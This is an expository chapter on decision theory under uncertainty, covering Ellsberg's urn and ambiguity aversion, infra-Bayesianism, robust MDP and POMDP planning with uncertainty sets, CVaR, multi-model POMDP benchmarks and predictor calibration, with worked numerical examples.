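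### Savage's axioms and Ellsberg's urn

The main argument for using a single probability distribution comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage began with an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. His axioms require, among other things, that the agent can rank all acts consistently and that its taste for an outcome does not depend on the state. He proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with one probability distribution and one utility function.

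The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the agent should rank them only by their outcomes inside it. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices many people make that violate this principle. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version in which an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mixture.

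| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do bets 3 and 4. By the sure-thing principle, the yellow payoff should make no difference, so someone who prefers bet 1 should also prefer bet 3. No single distribution fits both preferences, because preferring bet 1 implies that black is more likely than red, and preferring bet 4 implies that it is less likely. Maxmin expected utility fits both if the uncertainty set contains every possible mixture, as the last column shows.

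Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard the usual choices as a mistake that comes from a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, it makes sense to avoid bets on unknown odds because the person offering them may have rigged the odds, but people also avoid such bets when nobody is manipulating the urn. Tossing a fair coin to decide between betting on red and on yellow also removes the apparent disadvantage of the unknown colours, because it gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mixture, the same as betting on black.

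The ambiguity models also fail to predict some choices people make. The economist Mark Machina devised a choice with three outcomes in which four prominent models, including maxmin expected utility and smooth ambiguity aversion, predict indifference. *Ambiguity Aversion with Three Outcomes*, by Chen and Schonger, reports three experiments in which subjects instead preferred the act whose ambiguity concerned the low outcomes.

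### Aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity

An agent can choose cautiously without using a robust rule. Suppose the numbers for A, B and C are amounts of money and the agent's utility for an amount x is −exp(−cx). This curve flattens as x increases, so losses weigh more than equal gains. The agent trusts p = 0.65 completely and maximises expected utility. The next table gives the sure amount that the agent would value as much as each action.

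| Curvature c | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 | A |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | C |
| 0.2 | −3.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | B |

The choice moves from A to C to B, just as it did when the range of probabilities widened, but the cause here is risk aversion. Risk aversion concerns the spread of outcomes under known probabilities, while ambiguity aversion concerns doubt about the probabilities themselves. Only ambiguity aversion responds when the evidence for a probability changes but the probability stays the same. A risk-averse agent values A the same whether its 0.65 comes from 10,000 records or from a guess, while an ambiguity-averse agent values A less if the 0.65 is a guess.

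Ellsberg's bets separate ambiguity aversion from risk aversion because each bet pays either 10 or 0. An expected-utility agent that prefers 10 to 0 takes the bet it thinks more likely to win, however curved its utility function is, so risk aversion cannot explain the usual choices.

Bäuerle and Rieder apply caution only to uncertainty about the model. If p is known to be 0.65, their rule gives A its full expected utility of 3.7, however much the outcomes vary. If p is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.85, A's value at θ = 0.2 falls to 2.5. An agent's designers should therefore decide which kind of caution they want. If the utilities already allow for especially harmful losses, a robust rule makes a second deduction, which the designers need to justify by the quality of the evidence.

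### Refused information and broken plans

*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), a critique by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, appeared with several replies in a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. Its strongest objections concern what ambiguity-averse agents do when they choose in stages.

Suppose the agent will win 10 if the ball is yellow, and can also choose either black or red as a second winning colour. By maxmin expected utility it should choose red, since the lowest expected utility is 6.67 for red or yellow and 3.33 for black or yellow. Before it chooses, someone offers to reveal for free whether the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, and the agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, the probability of black ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of red from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected utility is now 3.33 for black and 0 for red, so the agent will choose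 black.

An agent that foresees this will refuse to look. Looking would replace a bet it now values at 6.67 with one it now values at 3.33, so it would pay up to 3.33 to avoid looking. An agent that does not foresee it may do worse by paying a small fee for the chance to bet on red or yellow, then switching to black. It ends up with the bet on black or yellow, which it could have had without paying the fee.

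The agent could avoid both problems by always keeping to its original plan, but its choices would then depend on costs it can no longer recover. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent buys a yellow prize of 10 for 3. The agent buys it, because a bet on red or yellow is worth 3.67 after the price is subtracted, while a bet on black alone is worth 3.33. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it bets on red as planned. If the price had been 4, the agent would not have bought the prize, and the same news would have led it to bet on black, even though the payoffs of the remaining bets differ by the same amounts in both cases.

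Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), replies that these results follow from an unavoidable trade-off under ambiguity. The sure-thing principle guarantees that an expected-utility agent chooses based only on what can still happen and carries out the plan it first thought best. An agent free to have any attitude to ambiguity must give up at least one of these properties in some situations. Siniscalchi would give up the guarantee that the agent follows its first plan, and have the agent anticipate its later choices when it plans. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that it is irrational to fail to foresee those choices and so lose for certain.

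On this view, the agent that refuses to look values commitment more than information. Siniscalchi changes the example so that information is useful. Without looking, the agent must bet on either black and yellow together or red alone. If it looks, it can bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on black or red otherwise. An agent that could commit to choosing red over black would look, because it would then win on red and yellow, and its value would rise from 3.33 to 6.67. Otherwise, the agent knows that it will choose black and gains nothing by looking.

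Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a physical urge, whereas an agent who dislikes the results of a way of reasoning about uncertainty can change it. Siniscalchi answers that if the agent still has the same preferences after reflecting on them, calling them irrational merely expresses the critic's own taste.

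The objection about information is weaker for an artificial agent if its designers can fix the whole policy in advance. Such an agent does not need to refuse information, because it will not depart from the plan. However, it will sometimes act differently in two situations with the same remaining possibilities. Another solution is to restrict the uncertainty sets so that the agent never comes to prefer departing from its plan. This restriction matters for robust planning over many steps.

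### Probabilities without a justification

Even if expected utility is the most consistent way to use probabilities, the agent still needs a basis for assigning them. Badings and colleagues point out that if an agent knows only the range of a car's mass, it has no logical reason to assign probabilities to the values in that range.

An arbitrary choice of prior can determine the decision. In the first section, the agent chooses between a sure 2 and a gamble that pays 10 or loses 100. Suppose it knows only that the gamble fails between 1% and 20% of the time. If it spreads its belief evenly over the failure rate, the average rate is 10.5% and the gamble is worth −1.55, so it should take the sure 2. If it spreads its belief evenly over the logarithm of the rate, which treats 1% to 2% as being as likely as 10% to 20%, the average is 6.3% and the gamble is worth about 3.0, so it should take the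 gamble. Either prior could be used to represent the same ignorance. A maxmin agent avoids choosing a prior by using the worst rate, 20%. It values the gamble at −12 and takes the sure 2.

In the same special issue, Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued that when an agent lacks enough information to form a prior, admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein granted in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

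But the limits of an uncertainty set can be just as arbitrary. The A, B and C example gives no reason to set the lower limit at 0.45 rather than 0.55, yet the choice between B and C depends on that limit. Data also soon reduce the influence of a reasonable prior. After 5 failures in 100 trials, the gamble is worth about 3.5 and 4.5 under the two priors above, so an agent using either prior would take it.

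Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing models do not justify Ellsberg's choices as rational, but holds that a rational agent facing ambiguity should aim at robustness. The agent's choices may then legitimately depend on the context and break the usual consistency conditions. Minimax regret depends on context in this way, as in the example with action D. This is a fault only if the agent's other options are irrelevant to how good a choice is.

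### When every hypothesis is wrong

More data help a Bayesian agent only if its hypotheses include the true world or something close to it. A small agent in a complicated world usually cannot meet this condition, because the world contains far more detail than the agent can represent.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between A, B and C, and state 1 occurs 60% of the time. The agent considers only two possible rates, 30% and 80%, and initially thinks them equally likely. After 100 occasions with 60 in state 1, Bayes' rule gives odds of more than 6,000 to 1 in favor of 80%, and further data make the agent more certain of this wrong rate. It chooses A, expecting an average payoff of 6.4, but receives an average of 2.8. C would have averaged 3.0.

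Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, designed infra-Bayesianism for this problem and began to publish it with Alexander Appel in 2020. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it may describe some features of the world and leave others open. For example, a hypothesis might claim that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and claim nothing about the rest. An agent can learn this pattern and use it without any model of the other digits. If ζ_i is the agent's initial belief in hypothesis H_i, it chooses the policy π with the highest

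Σ ζ_i min_{P ∈ H_i} E_P[U | π]

This rule uses expected utility across hypotheses and maxmin expected utility within each one. The true world now only has to belong to one of the sets, rather than match a hypothesis exactly. In the example, the hypothesis "between 50% and 90%" would contain the true rate of 60%.

Infra-Bayesianism also has an updating rule that prevents the reversals described above. When the agent learns that an event has occurred, it still counts the utility it expected, under each distribution, from the cases that did not occur. In the urn example with a yellow prize, let x be the probability of red, anywhere from 0 to 2/3. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent still counts 10(2/3 − x) for the yellow prize. Its score for red is 10x + 10(2/3 − x) = 6.67 for every x. Its score for black is 3.33 + 10(2/3 − x), which falls to 3.33 when x is 2/3. The agent therefore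 still chooses red and has no reason to avoid the information.

In Siniscalchi's terms, this agent gives up the principle that only what can still happen should matter. If yellow had paid nothing, the recorded amount would be zero and the agent would bet on black after the same news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection about sunk costs therefore applies to it. Its advantage over the Bayesian agent also depends on how much its hypotheses rule out. A set that contains nearly every possible world almost certainly includes the true one, but it guarantees very little and may make the agent as cautious as maximin.

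### Whether capable agents must have probabilities

Savage's theorem assumes that an agent has consistent preferences, which it might not. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from performance instead and asks what an agent must keep track of to do well at prediction tasks. Earlier proofs by Jonathan Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent does well on every goal and sees its state. Nayebi assumes only low average regret, allows random policies, and extends the argument to agents that do not see their state.

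In Nayebi's basic task, the agent bets on whether an event will follow a given sequence of actions. Its regret is the percentage by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. If the event has probability 0.9 and the agent makes the wrong bet 10% of the time, it wins with probability 0.82 instead of 0.9, a regret of 8.9%. If the event has probability 0.55, the same rate of wrong bets gives a regret of only 1.8%. Low regret therefore limits wrong bets on events whose probability is far from one half, but shows little about bets on events close to it. Suppose average regret is 2% and half the events have probabilities of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Nayebi's bound implies that the agent makes the wrong bet on at most 6% of that half.

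The same reasoning shows that the agent needs memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the event has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent that cannot tell them apart wins half its bets on average when it could win 90%, so its average regret is at least 44%.

These bets do not show that the agent has probabilities, because an agent that knows only whether each probability is above or below one half would make every bet correctly. Nayebi therefore adds bets in which the agent chooses between the event and a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. A perfect agent picks the event whenever the event's probability is above λ, so the value of λ at which it switches to the lottery reveals that probability. If the agent faces K evenly spaced values of λ and its average regret is δ, the probabilities estimated from its choices have a mean squared error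 of at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten values and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. With 1% regret, the limit rises to 0.15.

An ambiguity-averse agent can also do well on this test. Suppose an event has probability 0.65 and a maxmin agent trusts only a range of 0.55 to 0.75. It prefers the lottery once λ exceeds 0.55, so it chooses wrongly only when λ is between 0.55 and 0.65, and its average regret over all values of λ is about 0.8%. If the range is 0.45 to 0.85, the regret is about 3%. Adding bets against the event reveals the agent's caution. With the narrower range, it switches to the lottery at 0.25 on these bets, so the two recovered probabilities sum to 0.80 instead of 1. Regret can approach zero on all such bets only if the range shrinks to the true probability.

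The theorems show that an agent with very low regret on threshold bets must act as if it had nearly correct probabilities for the events in those bets. They do not show that it stores those probabilities explicitly, that it has probabilities for anything else, or that it maximises expected utility when some mistakes are much worse than others.

They also assume that each history gives every tested event one precise probability, and they measure regret against it. This excludes cases where the agent's evidence does not determine a probability, which is where Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is most appealing. An agent with enough experience to achieve low regret on such tests has little ambiguity left about those events. An agent facing a new kind of event may still have to choose with only a range of probabilities.

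## Planning many steps ahead for the worst plausible model

Maxmin expected utility, which judges an action by the least favourable distribution in an uncertainty set, applies to one choice at a time. In a sequential task, the agent may doubt the transition probabilities at every step, and how much an error matters depends on the rewards the agent could still collect afterwards. A robust MDP handles this by replacing the single distribution over next states with an uncertainty set P(s, a) for each state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst choice of distributions from those sets. Researchers often describe that choice as the move of an opponent called nature.

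Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended the usual step-by-step solution of an MDP to this problem. The value of a state becomes

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ P(s, a)} [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

As with an ordinary MDP, the planner starts from arbitrary values and applies the equation until they stop changing. The only new part is the inner minimum. If the sets are intervals, the planner can find this minimum by ranking the next states from worst to best and giving each in turn as much probability as the intervals allow. Badings and colleagues give an example in which an action reaches a good state with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and another state with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. In the worst case, the good state has probability 0.6 rather than its lower bound of 0.5, because the other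 state can have at most 0.4.

### A fast setting and a slow one

Suppose a machine has two settings. "Fast" pays 2 a step and keeps the machine running with a probability somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. "Slow" pays 1 and keeps it running with probability 0.95. A machine that stops pays nothing from then on, and γ is 0.9. If the agent always uses a setting that pays r and has survival probability p, its value satisfies V = r + 0.9pV, so

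V = r / (1 − 0.9p)

| Setting | Survival probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, worst case | 0.7 | 5.41 |
| Fast, midpoint | 0.8 | 7.14 |
| Fast, best case | 0.9 | 10.53 |
| Fast, average of the two extremes | 0.7 or 0.9, equally likely | 7.97 |
| Slow | 0.95 | 6.90 |

The robust rule picks slow, while both the midpoint and the average favour fast. Fast is better whenever p is above 0.789, which is more than half of the range. By running slow instead of fast, the agent gains 1.49 if p is 0.7 and loses 3.63 if p is 0.9.

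The average is higher than the midpoint because survival compounds, so a machine with p = 0.9 gains more relative to the midpoint than one with p = 0.7 loses. This holds only if p stays the same for the machine's life. If p were redrawn as 0.7 or 0.9 at each step, fast would be worth 7.14. An agent that replaces a range of models with a single model in the middle therefore does not average over the range.

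### Choosing the worst case separately

The robust Bellman equation assumes rectangularity, meaning that nature picks the worst distribution for each state and action without restricting its other picks. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the technical report behind the journal article, calls this a form of independence. Rectangularity lets the planner work backwards, solving one small problem per state and action. Without it, the worst distribution in one state may depend on nature's choice in another, so the planner has to search over whole models. Badings and colleagues report that this general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. *Markov Decision Processes Under Model Uncertainty* (Neufeld, Sester and Šikić, 2023) proves that repeating the best one-step answer also solves the infinite-horizon problem when states and actions are continuous,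 provided the sets of possible distributions vary smoothly and depend only on the current state and action.

Rectangularity can exaggerate danger when several probabilities have a common cause. Suppose the machine alternates between day and night shifts, and the engineers know that either heat or cold wears it out at the fast setting. If it is heat, the machine survives a day shift with probability 0.7 and a night shift with probability 0.9. If it is cold, the two probabilities are swapped. When the machine is equally likely to start on either shift, running fast is worth 7.02 under both explanations, and running slow is worth 6.90. But a rectangular set also allows a probability of 0.7 on both shifts. Running fast is then worth only 5.41 in the worst case, so the agent runs slow, even though neither explanation gives 0.7 on both shifts. The rule also assumes that the errors in different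 states are all at their worst at once, which is unlikely even when they are independent.

Nature may also change the probabilities over time. Suppose an action moves the agent left with an unknown probability q, anywhere from 0 to 1, and otherwise right. The agent earns 1 for going left on the first day and 1 for going right on the second. If q is fixed, the expected total is q + (1 − q) = 1, whatever q is. If nature can use q = 0 on the first day and q = 1 on the second, the total is 0. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter account of their work, consider the fixed version more natural statistically. Because it seems hard to solve, they solve the changing version as a bound on it. They prove that the gap between the two vanishes as the horizon grows if rewards are discounted but otherwise the same at every step. Nature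 then gains nothing by varying its choice, just as it would always use 0.7 for the fast machine.

A plan based on rectangular sets also does not allow for learning, as Blesch and Eisenhauer point out. If p is permanently either 0.7 or 0.9, surviving ten steps at the fast setting raises the odds that p is 0.9 from even to about 12 to 1. The robust equation still uses 0.7 for the eleventh step. The agent can rebuild its sets as data arrive, but its plan does not take into account what it will learn.

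### Building the set from data

A simple way to build a set is to estimate each probability and put an interval around it. If the machine survived 48 of 60 steps at the fast setting, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not need the approximation, gives 0.62 to 0.98. Badings and colleagues say such intervals are typically very conservative and are valid only if the probability stays the same while the agent collects data.

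The robust rule needs a lot of evidence before it chooses an action with a small advantage. If the survival rate stayed at 80%, the agent would switch to fast after about 5,000 observations with the normal interval and about 15,000 with Hoeffding's. The intervals must also be wider if many of them have to be correct at the same time. For 95% confidence that 1,000 intervals are all correct, with 60 observations each, Hoeffding's interval widens from 0.18 to 0.30 on either side of the estimate.

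Separate intervals also let several probabilities be wrong in the worst direction at once. Suppose an action leads to four states worth 0, 1, 9 and 10, each with an estimated probability of 0.25, for an average of 5. If each probability can be off by 0.1, the worst case moves 0.2 of probability from the two good states to the two bad ones, and the average falls to 3.2. An alternative is a distance ball, which limits the total change. If the absolute changes can add up to at most 0.2, each probability can still be off by up to 0.1, but the worst case moves only 0.1 of probability, from the best state to the worst, and the average falls to 4.0. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue against intervals because intervals can describe statistical error badly and lead to very cautious policies.

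Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(j) ln [ p(j) / q(j) ]

Finding the worst distribution in such a set only requires searching over a single number, so robust planning takes little more computation than ordinary planning. Blesch and Eisenhauer set the radius of the ball at F⁻¹(ω)/(2N), where N is the number of observations and F⁻¹(ω) is the quantile of a chi-squared distribution at confidence level ω. For the machine's 60 observations and 95% confidence, the radius is 3.84/120 = 0.032, and the ball covers probabilities from 0.69 to 0.89.

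The order of the two distributions in D can determine whether the agent allows for an event it has never seen. Suppose a machine has run for 100 steps without breaking down. Blesch and Eisenhauer's sets contain distributions p with a small D(p‖p̂), where p̂ is the observed frequency. This distance is infinite if p gives any probability to an event that was never observed, so the set excludes a breakdown at any confidence level below 100%. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood sets use D(p̂‖p) instead. At 95% confidence, such a set allows a breakdown probability of up to 1.9% per step. If the machine earns a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.9, its robust value is 8.5, compared with 10 when breakdowns are excluded.

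Neufeld and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball, which also accounts for the distance between outcomes. The worst-case model can give probability to an unseen outcome, but a large shift to a distant outcome uses more of the allowance than a small shift to a nearby one. They built such sets, and others based on normal distributions, from the returns of S&P 500 shares. Portfolios chosen with either kind of set did better than ordinary ones when the market was volatile or falling. A worst-case rule should help most in those conditions, so the result does not show that robust portfolios are better in general.

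### How much protection to buy

A larger set of plausible models protects the agent in more worlds but usually lowers its reward in the likely ones. Blesch and Eisenhauer measured this trade-off in a well-known problem about when to replace bus engines. Maintenance costs rise with a bus's mileage, and the manager can only estimate how far each bus will travel in a month. Blesch and Eisenhauer used records of 37 buses but raised the maintenance and replacement costs so that mileage would matter more to the decision.

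In the data, a bus travelled more than 10,000 miles in 1.2% of months. With 55 observations per mileage level, the average in the data, the worst-case figure was 1.7% at 50% confidence and 2.5% at 95%. With about half the data, the 95% figure rose to 3.2%. When the worst case at 95% confidence was true, an ordinary policy based on the estimates did about 14% worse than predicted.

Planning for the worst case made the manager more likely to keep an old engine at 75,000 miles. The probability of keeping it was 0.25 under the ordinary policy and 0.43 under the robust policy at 95% confidence. In this model, the manager pays for maintenance according to the mileage at the start of the month, so heavy use during the month makes maintaining the old engine now more attractive. A robust policy protects the agent's total reward under its model, so it may not look cautious to an outsider.

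The robust policy at 95% confidence did better than the ordinary one only if the true probabilities were at least as bad as the worst case at about 50% confidence. To find the best confidence level before seeing any data, Blesch and Eisenhauer simulated 100 samples of 55 observations for each of many possible mileage distributions. The level that gave the best minimum performance was 0.36, and the level that minimised maximum regret was 0.1. The ordinary policy had the best average performance when all the distributions were weighted equally. These figures are specific to the bus problem, but they show that even an agent that cares only about its worst case should not automatically use a 95% set. In this test the same distribution applied at every mileage level, so the rectangularity assumption was false, and it probably made the larger sets look worse.

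### Percentiles and tail averages

An agent with some belief about its models can be cautious without planning for the worst one. Under a percentile criterion, it judges a policy by the return the policy reaches in a chosen share of the models, such as 90%. Suppose the agent spreads its belief about the fast setting evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. Fast is then worth at least 5.68 in 90% of cases, which is less than slow's 6.90. Fast beats slow in only 56% of cases, so the agent would choose fast under this criterion only if it accepted a more than 44% chance of falling short.

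*Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes how to get a similar guarantee from data. The planner builds a region that contains the true parameters with probability 1 − β, then finds the policy with the best worst case in that region. The policy achieves at least this worst-case value whenever the region contains the true parameters, so it does so with probability at least 1 − β. The actual probability may be much higher, because the policy can also reach that value when some parameters lie outside the region.

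A percentile does not depend on how bad the excluded cases are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does, because it averages over the worst fraction α of cases. For the same even belief, fast has an average value of 6.19 in the worst half of the models. It has a higher CVaR than slow only if α is above about 0.82.

An agent can also apply CVaR to chance, when it trusts its model but wants to avoid bad luck. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, give the formula

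CVaR_α(X) = max_η { η − E[max(η − X, 0)] / α }

where X is the total reward. If X is 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 5, since half of the worst fifth of cases are failures.

A robust agent would reach the same figure if its uncertainty set contained every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. With α = 0.2, the worst distribution in this set raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.5, so the expected reward is again 5. Averaging the worst share α of outcomes is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution in this set, whatever the original distribution. The two kinds of caution still need different justifications, for the reasons given in the previous section.

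In a sequential problem, nature's limit of 1/α applies to the probability of a whole sequence of events. If nature has already multiplied the probability of one step's outcome by 1/α, it cannot increase the probability of the next. Consider two steps, each with a 10% chance of losing 10. In the worst tenth of cases, the average total loss is 11. If the agent applied α = 0.1 separately at each step, it would plan as if it were certain to lose 20, although that loss has a probability of only 1%. The step-by-step version fits the robust Bellman equation, but it is much more cautious. To plan for the CVaR of the total, the agent must track how much of the factor 1/α nature has left to use, or equivalently how much reward the agent has collected so far.

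### When the sensor model is uncertain too

In a robust POMDP, the agent can be unsure of both its state and its model. If the uncertainty sets cover the observation probabilities as well as the transition probabilities, the agent can no longer summarise its experience in a single belief. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem knows only that its hearing is between 65% and 85% reliable. After it hears the tiger on the left twice, the probability that the tiger is there lies between 0.775 and 0.970, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward between −14.7 and +6.7.

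How this set of beliefs develops depends on whether the model must stay the same over time. After one report for each side, any fixed reliability gives a belief of 0.5. But if reliability can vary between reports, the first could be 85% reliable and the second 65%, or the reverse, so the probability that the tiger is on the left can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that minimises over such a set after every report can also refuse information and break its plans, as described in the previous section.

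The value can also depend on who moves first and what each side observes. But in a robust MDP with rectangular sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that the value is the same whether the agent commits first, nature commits first, or they take turns. Nature can choose the worst transition probabilities for each action separately, so seeing the agent's action first gives it no advantage.

This is no longer true in general when the state is hidden. Suppose nature puts a prize worth 1 behind the left door with a probability q of its choice, and otherwise behind the right door, and the agent then opens one of them. If the agent can see the prize, it earns 1 whoever commits first. If the agent can't see the prize and commits to a door first, nature puts the prize behind the other door and the agent earns 0. If nature must commit to q first, its best choice is 0.5 and the agent earns 0.5 on average.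 The agent can also secure an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin to choose a door, provided nature does not see the result before placing the prize.

A robust POMDP must therefore specify the order of moves and what the agent and nature each observe. In Latha and colleagues' definition, each has its own observations. At every step, nature sees the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities, which it may change each time.

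### One fixed model out of several

That freedom is too generous to nature if the agent's uncertainty comes from a few experts who disagree, because only one model applies throughout. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study this case. They take a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but possibly different transitions, sensors and rewards. The agent wants the policy π with the highest

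min_i V_i(π)

where V_i(π) is its expected return if model i is true. The reward functions need a common scale. Otherwise, an expert who used larger numbers for the same outcomes could distort the choice.

Bovy and colleagues treat the true model as part of the hidden state, as in Bayes-adaptive planning, except that nature chooses the agent's initial belief about which model is true. Unlike the rectangular planner, the agent can then account for what it will learn.

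The agent may have to choose its plan at random to get the best guarantee. Suppose plan X is worth 8 if the first expert is right and 2 if the second is, while plan Y is worth 3 and 6 respectively. Either plan alone guarantees at most 3. If the agent picks X with probability 1/3 and Y otherwise, its expected value is 4.67 under either expert's model. It can't guarantee more, because X and Y are both worth 4.67 when the first expert's model has an initial probability of 4/9. If the correct model could depend on which plan the agent had picked, the guarantee would fall back to 3.

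For larger problems, Bovy and colleagues adapted a point-based planner of the kind described earlier. Their algorithm finds the initial belief at which its current plans do worst, improves the plans from there, and repeats. It stops when an upper and a lower bound on the value are close enough. They tested it with a discount factor of 0.95 and a one-hour time limit. In the RockSample problem, a robot on a grid looks for a good rock among two or three, with one model for each possibility. The bird problem concerns experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered species. The values in the table are lower bounds.

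| Problem | States | Models | Guaranteed value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, rocks near | 19 | 2 | 16.14 | Solved in 53 s |
| RockSample, rocks near | 99 | 2 | 14.54 | Solved in 1,281 s |
| RockSample, rocks near | 73 | 3 | 14.31 | Solved in 2,556 s |
| RockSample, rocks near | 99 | 3 | 13.30 | Gap of 2.25 after an hour |
| RockSample, rocks far | 33 | 2 | 13.02 | Solved in 1,589 s |
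| RockSample, rocks far | 51 | 3 | 8.15 | Gap of 5.34 after an hour |
| Birds | 3 | 3 | 69.62 | Solved in 2,039 s |
| Birds | 4 | 3 | 55.96 | Gap of 28.56 after an hour |

In the RockSample comparisons, the robust policy earned nearly as much reward as an agent that knew the right model, and far more than an agent that planned for the wrong one. But finding that policy took a lot of computation. On a three-by-three grid, the planner took about twice as long as solving each model separately when there were two models, 18 times as long with three, and 65 times as long with four. The bird problems are harder than typical random ones because Bovy and colleagues discarded easy cases. Of 100 random three-state problems with three experts who disagreed only about transitions and rewards, 65 took less than 30 seconds to solve.

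Disagreement about sensors was usually easier to handle than disagreement about transitions. In the four-state bird problem, the gap after an hour was 2.51 when only the sensors and rewards differed, and 19.57 when only the transitions and rewards differed. Bovy and colleagues prove that a planner can turn uncertain transitions into uncertain sensors by tracking a separate copy of the state for each model. With three states and three models, this takes 27 states.

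### Robust planning as a game

Bovy and colleagues also prove that their problem is a special case of a partially observable stochastic game, a game of chance and skill in which players may not see the whole state. Latha and colleagues connect the two kinds of problem in both directions for robust POMDPs with rectangular sets that have a finite number of corners. They split each step into two moves, in which the agent chooses an action and then nature chooses a corner of the uncertainty set. At the machine's fast setting, the corners are 0.7 and 0.9, and nature can produce any probability in between by choosing between them at random. Since one step becomes two moves, a discount factor of 0.81 per step becomes 0.9 per move.

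The conversion preserves the whole probability distribution of the total reward, apart from a constant scale factor. An algorithm for such games can therefore find robust policies for CVaR as well as for expected reward, although the converted game may still be too hard to solve. For problems with no time limit, Latha and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate the best discounted return to any accuracy. But no algorithm can always decide whether the best expected return is above a given threshold. This is already true of ordinary POMDPs, so robustness is not the cause.

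Robustness seems to make exact planning harder when the agent sees its state. An ordinary MDP can be solved in polynomial time, but Latha and colleagues prove that solving a robust one is at least as hard as solving a simple stochastic game, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. This is compatible with Nilim and El Ghaoui's finding that robustness adds little computation, because their algorithm gives an approximate answer for a fixed discount factor γ. The number of updates it needs grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

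## Checking whether confidence is justified, and declining to act

All the rules so far rely on inputs that the agent supplies, such as a belief, an error size or an uncertainty set. Following a rule correctly does not help if those inputs are wrong. An agent can check them by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Where it has no good forecast, it can ask for help or take a safe action.

### Calibration is not accuracy

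A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events it gives a probability of 0.9, for example, should occur 90% of the time. The agent that overrated its sensor in the tiger problem would fail this test. Finding this out by opening doors risks opening the one with the tiger behind it, so designers should test forecasts on recorded cases where they can.

A calibrated predictor may still be useless. Simeone points out that a predictor that always outputs the base rate, whatever it observes, is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the gamble A gains 10 when it works and loses 100 when it fails, while the safe action B gains 2. A works 99% of the time in easy situations and 87% of the time in hard ones, and easy and hard situations are equally common.

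| Predictor | Forecast, easy | Forecast, hard | Agent's choice | Value it expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.93 | 0.93 | Always A | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Informative and calibrated | 0.99 | 0.87 | A if easy, B if hard | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| Informative but overconfident | 0.999 | 0.95 | Always A | 7.2 | 2.3 |

The overconfident predictor can be repaired because it still separates easy situations from hard ones. The agent only needs to learn that when the predictor forecasts 0.95, the true probability is about 0.87. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling make this correction by fitting a few parameters to separate data. Neither method can improve the base-rate predictor, because its forecasts don't distinguish easy situations from hard ones.

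Calibration guarantees that an agent gets, on average, the value it expects. Across all the occasions when a calibrated predictor gives the same forecast q, the states occur with frequencies q, so action a earns an average of Σ q(s) U(a, s), which is the value the agent computes. Simeone concludes that taking the action with the highest computed value is the best the agent can do if it sees only the forecast. As with correct posterior means, the optimizer's curse does not arise. But the guarantee does not apply to each kind of situation separately. An agent with the base-rate predictor loses an average of 4.3 in hard situations and cannot tell this from its forecasts.

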